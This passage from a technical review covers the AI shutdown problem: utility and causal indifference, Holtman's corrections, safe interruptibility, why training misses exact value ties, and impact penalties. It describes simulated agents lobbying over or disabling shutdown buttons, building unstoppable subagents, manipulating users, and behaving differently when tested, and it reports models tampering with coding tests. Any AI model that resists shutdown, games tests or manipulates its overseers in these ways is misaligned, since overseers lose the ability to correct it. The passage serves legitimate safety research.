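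Carey's example shows that a compensating payment can cancel a large error. His faulty system has a reversed sign in its reward function, and in the worst case it expects a reward of 54 from an outcome that is worth −50 to people. It still lets people shut it down if it receives a reward equal to its own mistaken estimate for shutting down and would lose a little reward by avoiding the button.

Engineers could meet the condition in a learned system by building it around a single learned estimate of future reward. The system would use that estimate both to choose actions and to calculate the correction when someone pressed the button. Holtman argues that his proofs also apply to learning agents, as long as the agent's model of the world is consistent enough at any one time.

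Even such a program could end up with two estimates. MuZero, for instance, searches ahead before it moves, which improves on the raw estimate from its network. If a similar program valued a position at 103 after searching but calculated the correction from a raw estimate of 100, *e* would be −3, and the agent would give up as much as 1.2 in reward to lower the chance of a press by 0.4. The agent also acts before the program calculates the correction. This does no harm if the agent expects the later estimate to be right on average, but an agent that could foresee an overestimate would gain by getting someone to press the button at that moment.

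The condition is much harder to meet when engineers train a whole network on rewards. They can add a compensating payment to the training reward, but they would have to calculate it with a separate estimator. Nothing guarantees that its result will match the trained network's own estimate of the value of continuing, and engineers have no obvious place in the network to read that estimate. Utility indifference therefore solves the problem of estimating the payment only for agents whose parts engineers can write and connect.

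### What exact indifference leaves open

An agent that doesn't care whether people press the shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working. Carey shows that it can then take very little to change the outcome. His system can either pass through a state where people can shut it down or avoid that state. A tenth of the time, it has a faulty reward function and may cause a loss of 50, while people can gain at most 2.

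One version of the payment sets the reward for shutting down equal to what the system would expect to receive once it had reached the button state. If avoiding that state is slightly worse for the system than entering it, the system enters it, and people can get an expected value of 0.9 by giving the right instructions. If avoiding it is slightly better, the system avoids it, and no instructions give people a positive expected value. Carey considers the second case just as realistic as the first, because the system might find another use for the button's parts or computing power. He calls this version of the payment brittle.

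In Carey's other version, the payment equals the value the system would expect if it avoided shutdown. This includes the benefit of the detour, so the system no longer gains by taking it. But the system is now exactly indifferent, and often nothing determines what it does. Designers could make it defer to people whenever its options tie. Carey objects that shutting down would tie with the best alternative in every state where the system could shut down, so it would have to defer in all of them. There would then be little point in giving it autonomy. He leaves the problem unresolved.

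Holtman found the same sensitivity in his factory. He let an agent with his full correction press or disable the button, and varied how doing either would change the number of cars built in that step. If it would cut production by 1 percent, the agent left the button alone. If it would not change production, the agent was indifferent between leaving the button alone, pressing it and disabling it. If it would raise production by 1 percent, the agent always pressed or disabled the button.

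This is easier to fix than an error in the payment. Designers only need to make sure that tampering uses up some of the agent's resources, and don't have to make the side-effect exactly zero. Holtman suggests a design in which the agent keeps its normal reward function only as long as a remote centre sends it signed messages giving permission. People press the button by stopping the messages. To disable the button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre, and either would take resources that it could have used for cars. Any loss of resources, however small, is enough to deter an exactly indifferent agent. But every method of tampering has to cause such a loss, including the ones that designers haven't thought of.

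An indifferent agent also has no reason to build obedient subagents. Holtman let his agent build a second petrol line run by a subagent, which could either obey a stop signal or ignore it. Both kinds took the same resources to build. The main agent was indifferent between them, even though an unstoppable line would go on making ten unwanted cars a step after the stop button was pressed. In another test, people would want only electric cars after the button press, but the agent wouldn't give up a single car to prevent a later fault that would leave it unable to build them.

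These failures follow from the algebra. The agent maximizes *N*, its expected utility if nobody presses the button, so it plans as if nobody will. In one of Holtman's runs, the agent could predict the press exactly, but it still spent the last step before the press improving its petrol line, an improvement it never used.

Holtman's remedy adds a term to the reward function. Before the press, this term penalizes the agent by 10,000 whenever an agent taking over with the post-press reward function could expect to earn less than 5. With this term, the agent paid to prevent the fault and built the line that it could stop. The two numbers don't need to be exact, since the penalty only has to outweigh whatever the agent could gain by neglecting its equipment.

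The term protects only what the post-press reward function measures. In Holtman's example, a subagent builds petrol engines. The post-press function penalizes finished petrol cars but not engines, so it gives the agent no reason to make this subagent stoppable. Holtman expects capable agents to want control over their subagents anyway, in case their own plans change. That seems plausible, but an agent that plans as if nobody will press the button would want control for its own purposes, and might not keep the kind people need to stop the subagents.

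The multiplier of 0.9 was another attempt to solve the same problem. An agent that loses a tenth of its compensation cares a little about what happens after the press, and this was enough to stop it from building the unstoppable line. But the same concern also made the agent lobby, because an agent that cares enough about its prospects after a press to prepare for one will also care whether the press happens.

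### Managing the news

Another problem is how the agent can raise *N*, its expected utility given that nobody presses the button. It can work better, but it can also change the circumstances in which people press the button. If people press it only when things have gone badly, then "nobody pressed the button" is very good news, and *N* is high. Decision theorists call changing the circumstances for this reason managing the news, which means choosing an action for what it would indicate rather than what it would cause.

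Holtman simulated an example from Soares and colleagues. The agent can build ten cars as usual, or take a gamble that gives it 20 cars if it wins and none if it loses. Before it gambles, it builds a small arm that will press the button if it loses. Counting cars as units of utility and ignoring later steps, suppose that the chance of winning is 0.3:

- The usual plan is worth 10.
- The gamble without the arm is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the agent refuses it.
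- With the arm, the agent has always won if the button is unpressed, so *N* is 20. If the agent loses, the arm presses the button, and the correction brings its utility up to 20 as well. The gamble is worth 20, and the agent takes it.

The sum comes to 20 for any chance of winning above zero, so the agent would take this gamble even with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. In the simulation, an agent without any correction took the gamble when its chance of winning was 0.7 but not when it was 0.6, because losing would also cause the press. An agent with the correction from Soares and colleagues took it at every probability Holtman tested, the lowest of which was 0.3.

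The arm could be something more ordinary, such as an honest alarm that a trading program sets up so that its operators shut it down whenever a large bet fails. Operators would welcome the alarm, but the program now gets full compensation for every failed bet, so it has no reason to avoid bad ones. This happens even though the payment is exactly what the formula requires.

### Causal indifference

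Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, stops the agent from treating an unpressed button as news. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write it as a choice of the policy that maximizes

E[*R*<sub>N</sub> | do(not pressed)] + E[*R*<sub>S</sub> | do(pressed)],

where *R*<sub>N</sub> and *R*<sub>S</sub> play the same roles as *U*<sub>N</sub> and *U*<sub>S</sub>. The word "do" means that the agent imagines someone setting the button from outside, regardless of what would normally have led to a press. In the gamble, the agent imagines an unpressed button whether it wins or loses. With a chance of 0.3, the gamble is then worth 6 in the first term, against 10 for the usual plan. If the second term is the same for both, the agent refuses, and the arm makes no difference.

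The agent now plans for both cases, so it has a reason to keep its shutdown equipment working and to avoid building subagents that ignore a stop signal. It still has no reason to influence the button, because its actions can't change the weights the sum gives the two cases.

The payoffs don't have to balance either. In Carey and Everitt's proof, *R*<sub>S</sub> is a penalty for failing to shut down, and any large enough penalty works. Doubling it makes the agent prepare more carefully for a press, but no more inclined to cause or prevent one. Causal indifference therefore isn't a knife-edge solution with respect to the size of the payment.

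The need for exactness returns if the agent doesn't fully ignore its influence on the button. Suppose training produces an agent that gives 99 percent of its weight to the causal objective and 1 percent to an ordinary objective, under which carrying on is worth 100 more than being shut down. Lowering the chance of a press by 0.4 gains it 40 on the ordinary objective, or 0.4 after weighting. An error of −1 in the compensating payment gave it the same incentive. An engineer who writes the agent's planner can set this weight to exactly zero, but training might only bring it close to zero, and whether the agent interferes would then depend again on how much it loses by doing so.

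Carey and Everitt also work out what each method must assume to keep people in control. They call people vigilant if those people ask for shutdown whenever shutdown would be better for them than letting the agent go on.

| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| People's judgement | The agent's best plans leave people vigilant | The agent's best plans leave people vigilant |
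| Ability to obey | After any first action the agent would choose, it can still shut down | At least one possible policy always obeys |
| Chance of a request | Never 0 or 1, whatever the agent does | No assumption |
| Harm from shutting down | None under any policy | None under the agent's best plans |
| Result | The agent obeys the requests that actually arise | The agent would also obey requests that wouldn't normally have arisen |

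Both methods depend heavily on people staying vigilant, and neither ensures that people do. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Indifference removes the chatbot's incentive to manipulate the user to avoid a shutdown request. But the chatbot may still manipulate the user to prolong conversations, and the user may then fail to ask for shutdown.

In the formal version, half the time the user would be better off if the agent shut down. Both kinds of indifferent agent choose to manipulate the user because doing so increases their task reward, and any increase is enough. Although they obey every request they receive, the user's expected utility is −¼, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down. Adjusting the payment would not help, because the agent manipulates the user for task reward rather than to affect the button.

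### Holtman's correction

Holtman keeps the compensating payment but calculates it at a different point. The formula from Soares and colleagues uses what the agent, just before the press, would expect if nobody pressed the button. This fails if the agent was certain that someone would press it, because an expected value that depends on an impossible event is undefined, like a division by zero. Holtman's simulated agent routinely predicts the press with certainty. When he set the undefined value to zero, the agent lobbied.

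He next removed the conditions about pressing but still calculated the correction from the step before the press. The agent stopped lobbying when its lobbying was weak, and lobbied for an early press when its lobbying was powerful. The correction in this version counts the nine petrol cars that the agent builds while it lobbies, at 2 each under the old reward function and −2 each under the new one. The difference gives the agent an unintended bonus of 36 at the time of the press. Because the agent discounts later rewards, the bonus is worth more to it when the press comes early.

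Holtman's final correction is what the agent could earn from the state just after the press with its old reward function, minus what it could earn from that state with the new one. The correction doesn't give back cars the agent has already lost in a gamble, so the agent gambles only if its chance of winning is at least one half, just as it would without the arm. With this correction, the agent didn't lobby in any run of the basic factory simulation, even when one lobbying action could move the press by five steps.

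He also proves that the agent acts like an ordinary worker before the press and switches to its new goals afterwards. The proof assumes that

- the agent's chosen actions preserve its reward function,
- rewards don't depend on which reward function the agent is running, and
- the physical world doesn't react to which reward function the agent is running.

Holtman discovered the problem that the last assumption rules out when he couldn't complete the proof without it. The correction subtracts what an agent with only the post-press function would earn. Suppose the agent builds a device that inspects its computer and sabotages electric car production if it finds that function there. The real agent runs the combined function, so the device goes off only in the calculation, where it lowers the amount subtracted and so raises the payment. In the simulation, the agent created a positive *e* by building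 the device, then lobbied for an early press.

Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. He removes it by changing the calculation to give the imagined agent the same reward function as the real one, so the device has nothing to detect. This version needs only the assumption that the agent preserves its reward function.

Holtman thinks that part of the earlier pessimism came from Soares and colleagues' model, which places the reward function outside the world. Nothing can damage it there, so the agent has no reason to protect it. When he puts the function inside the world, the agent usually does protect it, including the part that governs its behaviour after the button is pressed. But the agent will give up the correction if it is offered enough in return. When a visitor offered it free petrol cars to delete the correction, it refused four cars but accepted six, and then began lobbying. A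 penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000. A much larger penalty would have its own dangers, because the agent might devote excessive resources to protection against meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatened to alter its function.

Holtman concludes that his agent meets all five of the requirements that Soares and colleagues set for corrigibility, along with a sixth about keeping equipment in working order. Three years later, Carey and Everitt counted his paper among the work on utility indifference and wrote that no algorithm so far satisfied all of Soares and colleagues' criteria. Their judgement looks right about subagents, since Holtman relies there on an incentive that he expects but doesn't prove. He also notes that an agent can meet all six requirements and still lobby for other reasons. His result is much stronger for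 lobbying to change the time of the press. He gets an exact balance that nobody has to estimate beforehand, in an agent that calculates its own payment and keeps the calculation intact.

### Safely interruptible learning

All these designs start with an agent that can already predict a press. An agent that is still learning can develop a problem earlier, because interruptions become part of its experience and may teach it to avoid the places where people interrupt it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that Q-learning, a standard training algorithm, already avoids this problem under suitable conditions. Carey and Everitt describe the paper's approach as a variant of utility indifference for agents that make decisions in sequence.

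For example, suppose a robot can do a job in the yard worth 10 or a job indoors worth 6. On half its trips to the yard, someone takes over the controls and brings it back inside, so it earns nothing. An algorithm that averaged the robot's actual results would value the yard at 5 and teach the robot to stay indoors. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available in it, even if the robot did something else there. It learns from the uninterrupted trips that the yard job is worth 10, so it values the yard at 10 and the robot keeps going out.

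Nobody has to estimate a compensating payment here. The algorithm's update rule keeps interruptions from affecting the values it learns, however much reward is lost. But this depends on how the algorithm records an interruption. In the example, it records an action that someone else chose, and the robot then carries on learning. If the interruption instead shut the robot down and ended the run, the algorithm would record that half the trips to the yard led to a final state worth 0. It would then value the yard at 5, and the robot would learn to stay indoors.

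## Why does machine-learning training miss exact targets?

Training rarely hits an exact target because engineers choose an agent's rewards and data, not its utilities. Many networks would score equally well on the same rewards and data, and which one training produces depends on details that nobody chose with shutdown in mind. These details seldom matter when the best action is much better than the alternatives, but when two actions tie, any one of these details can determine what the system does.

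Thornley gives four reasons why training may miss its target. Engineers may choose the wrong rewards, agents may learn the wrong lesson even from correct rewards, nobody can check what an agent has learned, and an agent may start working against its trainers partway through training. Even without these problems, errors arise because agents learn from finite data and engineers keep changing systems after training.

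### Wrong rewards and wrong lessons

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) describes a case of wrong rewards in the training of OpenAI's o3-mini models on coding tasks. The grader rewarded the models for passing tests but couldn't detect tampering with the tests, and the models learned to cheat. They didn't learn to cheat when a stricter grader penalized tampering. The penalty only had to make cheating earn less reward than honest work, so a wide range of penalties would have worked, whereas a reward that balances stopping against carrying on has no such range.

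Even a perfectly balanced reward may not produce a balanced agent. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 whether it stops or carries on. It will score 10 if it always stops, always carries on, or tosses a coin to decide. Because these scores are equal, the reward gives the training algorithm no signal for correcting an agent that favors one option.

When engineers train a language model with rewards, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model, the network as it was before this stage. Xu points out that when two answers earn equal reward, this penalty breaks the tie in favour of the base model's habits. In the simplest case, a single choice between two answers, optimal training multiplies the base model's odds by a factor that depends on the difference in reward. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay the same, so a model that gave one answer 70 percent of the time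 before training would still do so afterwards.

Agents can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the rewards equally well. When experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent went to the end instead.

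Rewarding an agent for stopping could lead to the same mistake. In a hypothetical example, carrying on is worth between 9 and 11 in every training task, and the reward for stopping always equals that value. An agent that values stopping exactly as much as carrying on fits these tasks perfectly, but an agent that always values stopping at 10 is never wrong by more than 1. If the second agent later gets a task where carrying on is worth 500, it has a strong reason to resist shutdown because it still values stopping at 10.

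### The action gap

Even if the rewards are right and the agent is learning the right lesson, it has to estimate values from a limited number of attempts. If the total reward from carrying on varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 10, the average of 100 attempts typically misses the true value by about 1, and the average of 10,000 attempts by about 0.1. Each tenfold gain in precision requires a hundred times as much data. A network also uses the same weights for many situations, so it may be unable to represent the exact value of each one.

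Whether these errors matter depends on the action gap, which *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) defines as the difference in value between the best action and the second-best. An agent still picks the best action if its estimate for each action is off by less than half the gap. For example, if an agent values stopping and carrying on equally but loses 0.01 by interfering with its shutdown button, the gap between leaving the button alone and interfering is 0.01, so the agent can tolerate an error of just under 0.005 in each estimate. If it loses nothing by interfering, the gap is zero and it can't tolerate any error.

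Bellemare and colleagues illustrate a small gap between the values of two choices with an agent that has an endless supply of cake. At each step it can eat for a reward of 1 or abstain for no reward. Each time it eats, it has a 50% chance of entering a bad state permanently. The state is just bad enough that eating once and then abstaining is worth −ε, where ε is a small positive number. Always abstaining is worth 0, so the gap is ε. An estimate that is off by ε can lead the agent to the worst possible behavior, which is to eat at every step.

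Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent values each step's rewards at 90 percent of the previous step's (γ = 0.9). An agent that always eats is almost certain to end up in the bad state, yet its expected total reward is only about 0.018 below the best possible, because the cake nearly makes up for the bad state. An engineer would hardly notice this difference in the scores, and a training algorithm that relies on them would get only a weak signal for correcting the behavior. Near a tie, an agent can behave quite differently from the way its designers intended and still earn almost the maximum reward.

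As a remedy, Bellemare and colleagues propose a learning rule that lowers the estimated value of inferior actions without changing which policy is best. In the cake example, the new rule values eating as if the agent would keep eating until it entered the bad state, which widens the gap from 0.01 to about 0.018. A one-line change of this kind significantly improved DQN, a program that learns to play Atari games. But the remedy doesn't help with an exact tie, because neither action is inferior. Bellemare and colleagues count a rule as preserving the best policy if at least one of the best actions remains best, so such a rule could even break the tie.

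### Small changes in reward

Xu proves more generally that an agent's values change smoothly with its rewards, but its choices can change abruptly. If no reward changes by more than *d*, no action's optimal value changes by more than *d*/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, a reward error of 0.001 can change a value by up to 0.1.

A small enough change in the rewards leaves a clearly best action best, but when two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change can make either one the only best action. To prove this, Xu adds a small amount ε to the value of one tied action and works out which rewards would have produced the new values. These rewards differ from the old ones by at most ε(1 + γ), which is less than 2ε.

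An agent's behaviour still jumps if it chooses at random between tied actions. Suppose it chooses evenly among *m* tied actions. After a tiny change in favour of one, it picks that action every time. A fraction (*m* − 1)/*m* of its choices has switched to that action, which is half for two actions and two-thirds for three.

Engineers use this effect deliberately. If a model can reach the right answer by a short route or a long one, a small penalty on length makes the short route the better choice. A similar penalty could accidentally end an agent's indifference to shutdown. Suppose an agent's rewards for stopping and carrying on are exactly equal, and an engineer adds a penalty of 0.001 per step. Carrying on for another 100 steps now earns 0.1 less than stopping, so the agent prefers to be shut down.

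These theorems describe optimal agents, which real training only approximates. They allow for small changes that preserve a tie, such as raising the value of both actions by the same amount, but a random error would almost never do that. Many ties are harmless. As Xu notes, several words are often equally good ways to continue a sentence, and it usually doesn't matter which one a model picks. A tie between stopping and carrying on is different, because people care a great deal about which one an agent does.

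### Choosing with some randomness

The jump becomes a slope if the agent doesn't always take the action with the highest value. Under a common rule called softmax, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to *e*<sup>β*Q*</sup>, where *Q* is the action's value to the agent. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly differences in value affect the choice.

In a constructed example, two actions should have equal values, but an error makes one seem better by 0.1. The agent picks the better-seeming action with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−0.1β</sup>). The last column of the table shows how often the same agent would choose the worse of two actions whose values really differ by 1.

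| Inverse temperature β | Chance of picking the action favoured by the error | Chance of picking an action that is worse by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | practically 0 |

At β = 1 the error hardly affects the agent's behaviour, but the agent makes a serious mistake about a quarter of the time. At β = 100 it avoids serious mistakes, but the error determines almost every choice. Xu proves a general version of this trade-off. Under softmax, a change of *d* in the rewards alters at most a fraction β*d*/(2(1 − γ)) of the agent's choices. A lower β makes behaviour more stable, but the agent takes inferior actions more often.

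Softmax also doesn't make an agent leave its shutdown button alone. If leaving the button alone, blocking it and pressing it are all equally good, a softmax agent interferes two-thirds of the time, even with no error. For the agent to leave the button alone 99 percent of the time, each kind of interference must be worth about 5.3/β less than leaving it alone. This again requires a gap in value that is larger than the likely errors.

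### Checking and changing a trained system

Since nobody can read an agent's utilities from its network, engineers would have to infer a balance from its behaviour, and detecting a small imbalance takes many trials. In the example with β = 1, it takes about 1,600 trials to distinguish a probability of 0.525 from 0.5 by two standard errors. If the error in value is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the probability is 0.5025 and it takes about 160,000 trials. Those trials only cover the situations that engineers think to set up. And if an agent has started working against its trainers, it could choose each option equally often whenever it recognizes a test.

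An imbalance too small to notice in testing can still matter after deployment. People who run language models often lower the temperature to get more predictable answers, which raises β. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely option, so it would always make a choice that it had previously made 52.5 percent of the time.

Engineers often fine-tune a network, which means training it further on new tasks, and this might also disturb a balance. If the new tasks never involve shutdown, nothing in the training would restore the balance. Suppose each of 100 rounds of fine-tuning randomly raises or lowers the difference between the values of stopping and carrying on by around 0.01. The total shift would typically be about 0.1, which would break a tie but leave a gap of 1 largely intact.

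Engineers also compress models by storing their numbers with fewer digits. The effect on a near-tie is hard to predict. For example, rounding to one decimal place turns values of 10.04 and 10.06 into 10.0 and 10.1, so a difference of 0.02 becomes five times as large. It also turns 9.96 and 10.04 into 10.0 and 10.0, which removes a difference of 0.08. (Compression actually rounds a network's weights rather than its final values, so the real effects are messier.)

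### Many situations

An agent has to behave well in many situations, which makes the problem worse. Suppose it faces 1,000 situations and has a 99 percent chance of being within tolerance in each. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that it is within tolerance in all of them is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004.

This is too pessimistic for a system that learns general rules, because its errors in similar situations tend to occur together. If ten separate rules cover 100 situations each, and each rule has a 99 percent chance of being good enough, the chance that all ten are good enough is about 90 percent. If a single such rule covers all 1,000 situations, the chance is 99 percent. The average number of failures is ten in all three cases, but with a single rule the system either works in every situation or fails in every one.

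A general rule helps produce an exact tie only if it guarantees equality. A program can guarantee this by giving an agent a reward equal to the agent's own estimate of the value of continuing. If a network has learned the rule only approximately, the chance of an exact tie is zero in each situation, however closely its errors are related.

### Goals that fit the training

The theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* also depends on how much a system generalizes. It concerns the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. After training, the agent enters a new state, from which it can reach only other new states. One of its actions there shuts it down. The agent never visited these states in training, so their rewards could be anything, and swapping the rewards of two of them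 produces another goal that fits the training just as well.

The proof uses such swaps. For example, suppose a goal assigns 5 to the shutdown state, which the agent can enter only once, and 2 to a state it can keep revisiting. Suppose also that, after discounting, all its visits to the second state are together worth two immediate visits. Shutting down is then worth 5 and revisiting is worth 4, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two values makes shutting down worth 2 and revisiting worth 10, so the agent avoids shutdown.

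If the agent could revisit *n* states often enough, there are *n* such swaps. For each goal that leads to shutdown, at least *n* others lead the agent to avoid shutdown. If training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal, the probability of avoiding shutdown is at least *n*/(*n* + 1). With 99 such states, it is at least 99 percent.

The result depends on several simplifying assumptions:

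- The agent learns a goal, and training picks this goal at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative, which rules out agents that would seek shutdown to escape losses.
- The agent cares enough about later rewards.
- None of the states it can now reach appeared in training.

Thorstad objects to treating the choice of goal as random. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. The person could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or use it to frighten children. Having several bad options doesn't make them much less likely to walk away, because they have already learned not to steal. Thorstad argues that AI systems likewise learn to recognize features such as theft, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent could learn from other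 situations to honour shutdown requests.

This is a good objection to reading *n*/(*n* + 1) as a forecast for real systems. The paper lists the random choice among the assumptions that later work should relax. Thorstad accepts that systems don't always behave well in unfamiliar situations, and that including more shutdown requests in training might help.

But his example doesn't make exact balances easier to learn. Someone who has learned not to steal won't take the snake as long as their reluctance to steal outweighs their desire for it, which leaves plenty of room for error. An agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests could have similar room for error. When a system generalizes from similar cases, it assigns similar values to new ones, so two values that need to be equal may come out only roughly equal.

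### When small changes are safe

If an agent loses enough by avoiding shutdown, it can remain willing to shut down when its environment changes slightly. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove two theorems of this kind in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*.

The first concerns nearly optimal agents with a known reward function. Suppose that in the original environment, every policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best reaches shutdown in at most *N* steps on average. Then there is some distance δ such that, in any environment less than δ away from the original, every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down in at most *N* + 1 steps on average, provided that no other state in the new environment is within √δ of a shutdown state. The distance measures differences in rewards and in what the agent's actions lead to.

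The proviso rules out what Gunter and colleagues call playing dead. In their counterexample, the new environment contains a state that closely resembles shutdown but gives the agent a tiny reward and a small chance of leaving. Every action that used to lead to shutdown now leads to this state. The two environments can be arbitrarily similar, but no near-optimal agent in the new one ever shuts down.

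This theorem is compatible with the knife-edge argument because it requires that, in the original environment, any policy that takes too long to shut down falls short of the best policy by at least a margin ε. An exactly indifferent agent loses nothing by carrying on, so it doesn't meet this requirement for any positive ε, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The second theorem applies to a fixed system, such as a language model whose weights no longer change. The system's choice probabilities must vary smoothly with its internal representation of its input. A sufficiently small change in the inputs or the environment then lowers the probability that the system eventually shuts down by less than the size of the change multiplied by

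*k* × 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)).

Here *k* is the number of shutdown states, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of transition probabilities. A larger λ means the system is slower to leave the states from which it could still reach shutdown. With one shutdown state and λ at 0.9, the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.0001 lowers the probability by at most about 1 percentage point. With λ at 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100, and the bound for the same change is above 1. A probability can't fall by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

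Xu's jumps can still occur despite this smoothness, because they happen when a change in the rewards leads training to produce a different agent. The theorem applies to a fixed agent when only its surroundings change, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning, although Gunter and colleagues suggest comparing base models with fine-tuned ones in future work.

They also warn that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to be useful. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, and its internal representations of the two are further apart. Their definition of safety is narrow, since an agent can resist shutdown for a long time and still count as safe if it eventually shuts down.

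### Simple conditions

Thornley thinks engineers should look for simple conditions to train, because complex ones make all four of his problems worse. An aversion to resisting shutdown is complex because it depends on what people want. A user may leave an agent running because it manipulated them or because it did good work, and only the manipulation counts as resistance. His example of a simple condition is transitivity in the agent's reliable choices.

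He cites four papers, published between 2019 and 2024, on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions to support the general claim that simple conditions are easier to instil. The claim is plausible, but this tendency doesn't always favour what engineers intended. In CoinRun, for example, going to the end of the level is at least as simple as going to the coin.

A simple condition can still be a knife edge. One example is "stopping and carrying on are equally good". Transitivity is just as simple to state but isn't a knife edge, because an agent that follows any utility function chooses transitively, even if its utilities are slightly wrong.

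## Do penalties and limits on optimisation need the same precision?

Designs that restrain an agent in everything it does usually work over a range of settings, so they don't need an exact balance. Engineers must set a parameter, such as the weight on a penalty, strictly enough to prevent harm and loosely enough to let the system do useful work. The range of settings that do both can be wide, but it can also be empty, for instance when the system's measure of harm is too inaccurate.

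Engineers want penalties and limits on optimisation because the goal they write down only approximates what people want. The forum post *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* describes the hope that the two goals stay connected as long as an AI doesn't pursue the written one too hard.

### Impact penalties

An impact penalty lowers an agent's utility when the agent changes the world a lot. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose the utility function

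*U* = *u* − μ*R*,

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures impact, and the weight μ sets how much impact counts. An agent with only the goal of making paperclips might take over the Earth's resources to make more of them. With a suitable penalty, it would make a few more paperclips and leave everything else alone.

Since every action changes something, *R* has to measure only the changes that matter. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the agent is on with one in which nobody ever managed to turn it on. One of their measures describes each world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is then the largest difference that turning on the agent makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that no agent could gain great power without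 affecting some of these facts.

In a constructed example, plan A gains 10 with an impact of 1, and plan B gains 100 with an impact of 50. The agent's three options then have these utilities:

- doing nothing: 0
- plan A: 10 − μ
- plan B: 100 − 50μ

Plan A beats doing nothing if μ is below 10, and beats plan B if 49μ is more than 90, so the agent chooses A at any weight between about 1.84 and 10. An engineer who aims for 5 can miss by 3 in either direction without changing what the agent does.

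Now suppose the agent wrongly measures B's impact as 9. Plan B seems to be worth 100 − 9μ, which is above zero at any weight below about 11.1. B also beats A at these weights, so the agent doesn't choose A at any weight. As the engineer lowers the weight, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to carrying out plan B.

The window closes when B offers at least as much gain per unit of measured impact as A. Plan A gains 10 per unit. Plan B gains 2, but the error in measuring its impact makes this look like 11.1. The tolerance in this example is generous, since the agent could underestimate B's impact by any factor less than five and still leave a window. Once the error reaches a factor of five, setting the weight more precisely doesn't help.

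The window also closes if plan B gains too much. If B gains 1,000 and its impact is correctly measured as 50, it gains 20 per unit of impact. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want to cap *u* at a level the agent can easily come close to. If the cap is 12, B can gain only 12, and the agent chooses A at any weight between about 0.04 and 10.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, tested an impact measure that a learning agent can calculate. The agent has a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Before it acts, it compares how well it could pursue each of these goals after the action with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. The agent's reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

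*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅).

*R* is now the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing, and *Q*<sub>i</sub> is the most the agent could earn from then on by pursuing auxiliary goal *i*. The division expresses the total change as a fraction of what the agent could earn after doing nothing, and λ is the weight on that fraction. If the *Q*<sub>i</sub> add up to 50 after doing nothing, and an action changes them by 10 in total, a weight of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.13.

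Turner and colleagues' agents moved around small grids. In one grid, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck. Five random auxiliary goals were enough for the agent to avoid this. When the penalty's weight, λ, was small, the side effect returned, and when λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the run, which left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal and so incurred a penalty of λ. Reaching the goal was therefore worth 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

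The default weight of 0.67 was inside this window, but the right weight depends on the scale of the task reward. Turner and colleagues prove that if designers multiply the task reward by some number, they must multiply λ by the same number to keep the agent's behaviour unchanged.

Another grid tested whether the agent would let itself be switched off. The run ended after two steps unless the agent disabled an off-switch, and the best outcome was for it to leave the switch alone. The version that had done well with the crate disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, so no single value of λ could make it both useful in the first grid and safe in the second.

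This version's measure was at fault because it compared disabling the switch with waiting for a single step, after which the agent could still disable the switch. In a simplified calculation with one auxiliary goal, that comparison gives a penalty of 1 before scaling, whereas comparing with a shutdown gives 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the paper's γ of 0.996. A version that looked nine steps ahead passed all five of the paper's tests at a weight of 0.67.

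The penalty also has to count increases in ability. An agent penalised only for decreases disabled the switch, because shutdown would have left it less able to pursue its auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues count changes in both directions because they want an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it. They pursue this through a general restraint, so designers don't have to match a payoff for shutdown to the value of carrying on.

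A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with many more opportunities for side effects, and used a single learned auxiliary goal. In one example, an agent trained only on the game's reward destroyed fragile green cells, while an agent with the penalty preserved them.

### Quantilizers

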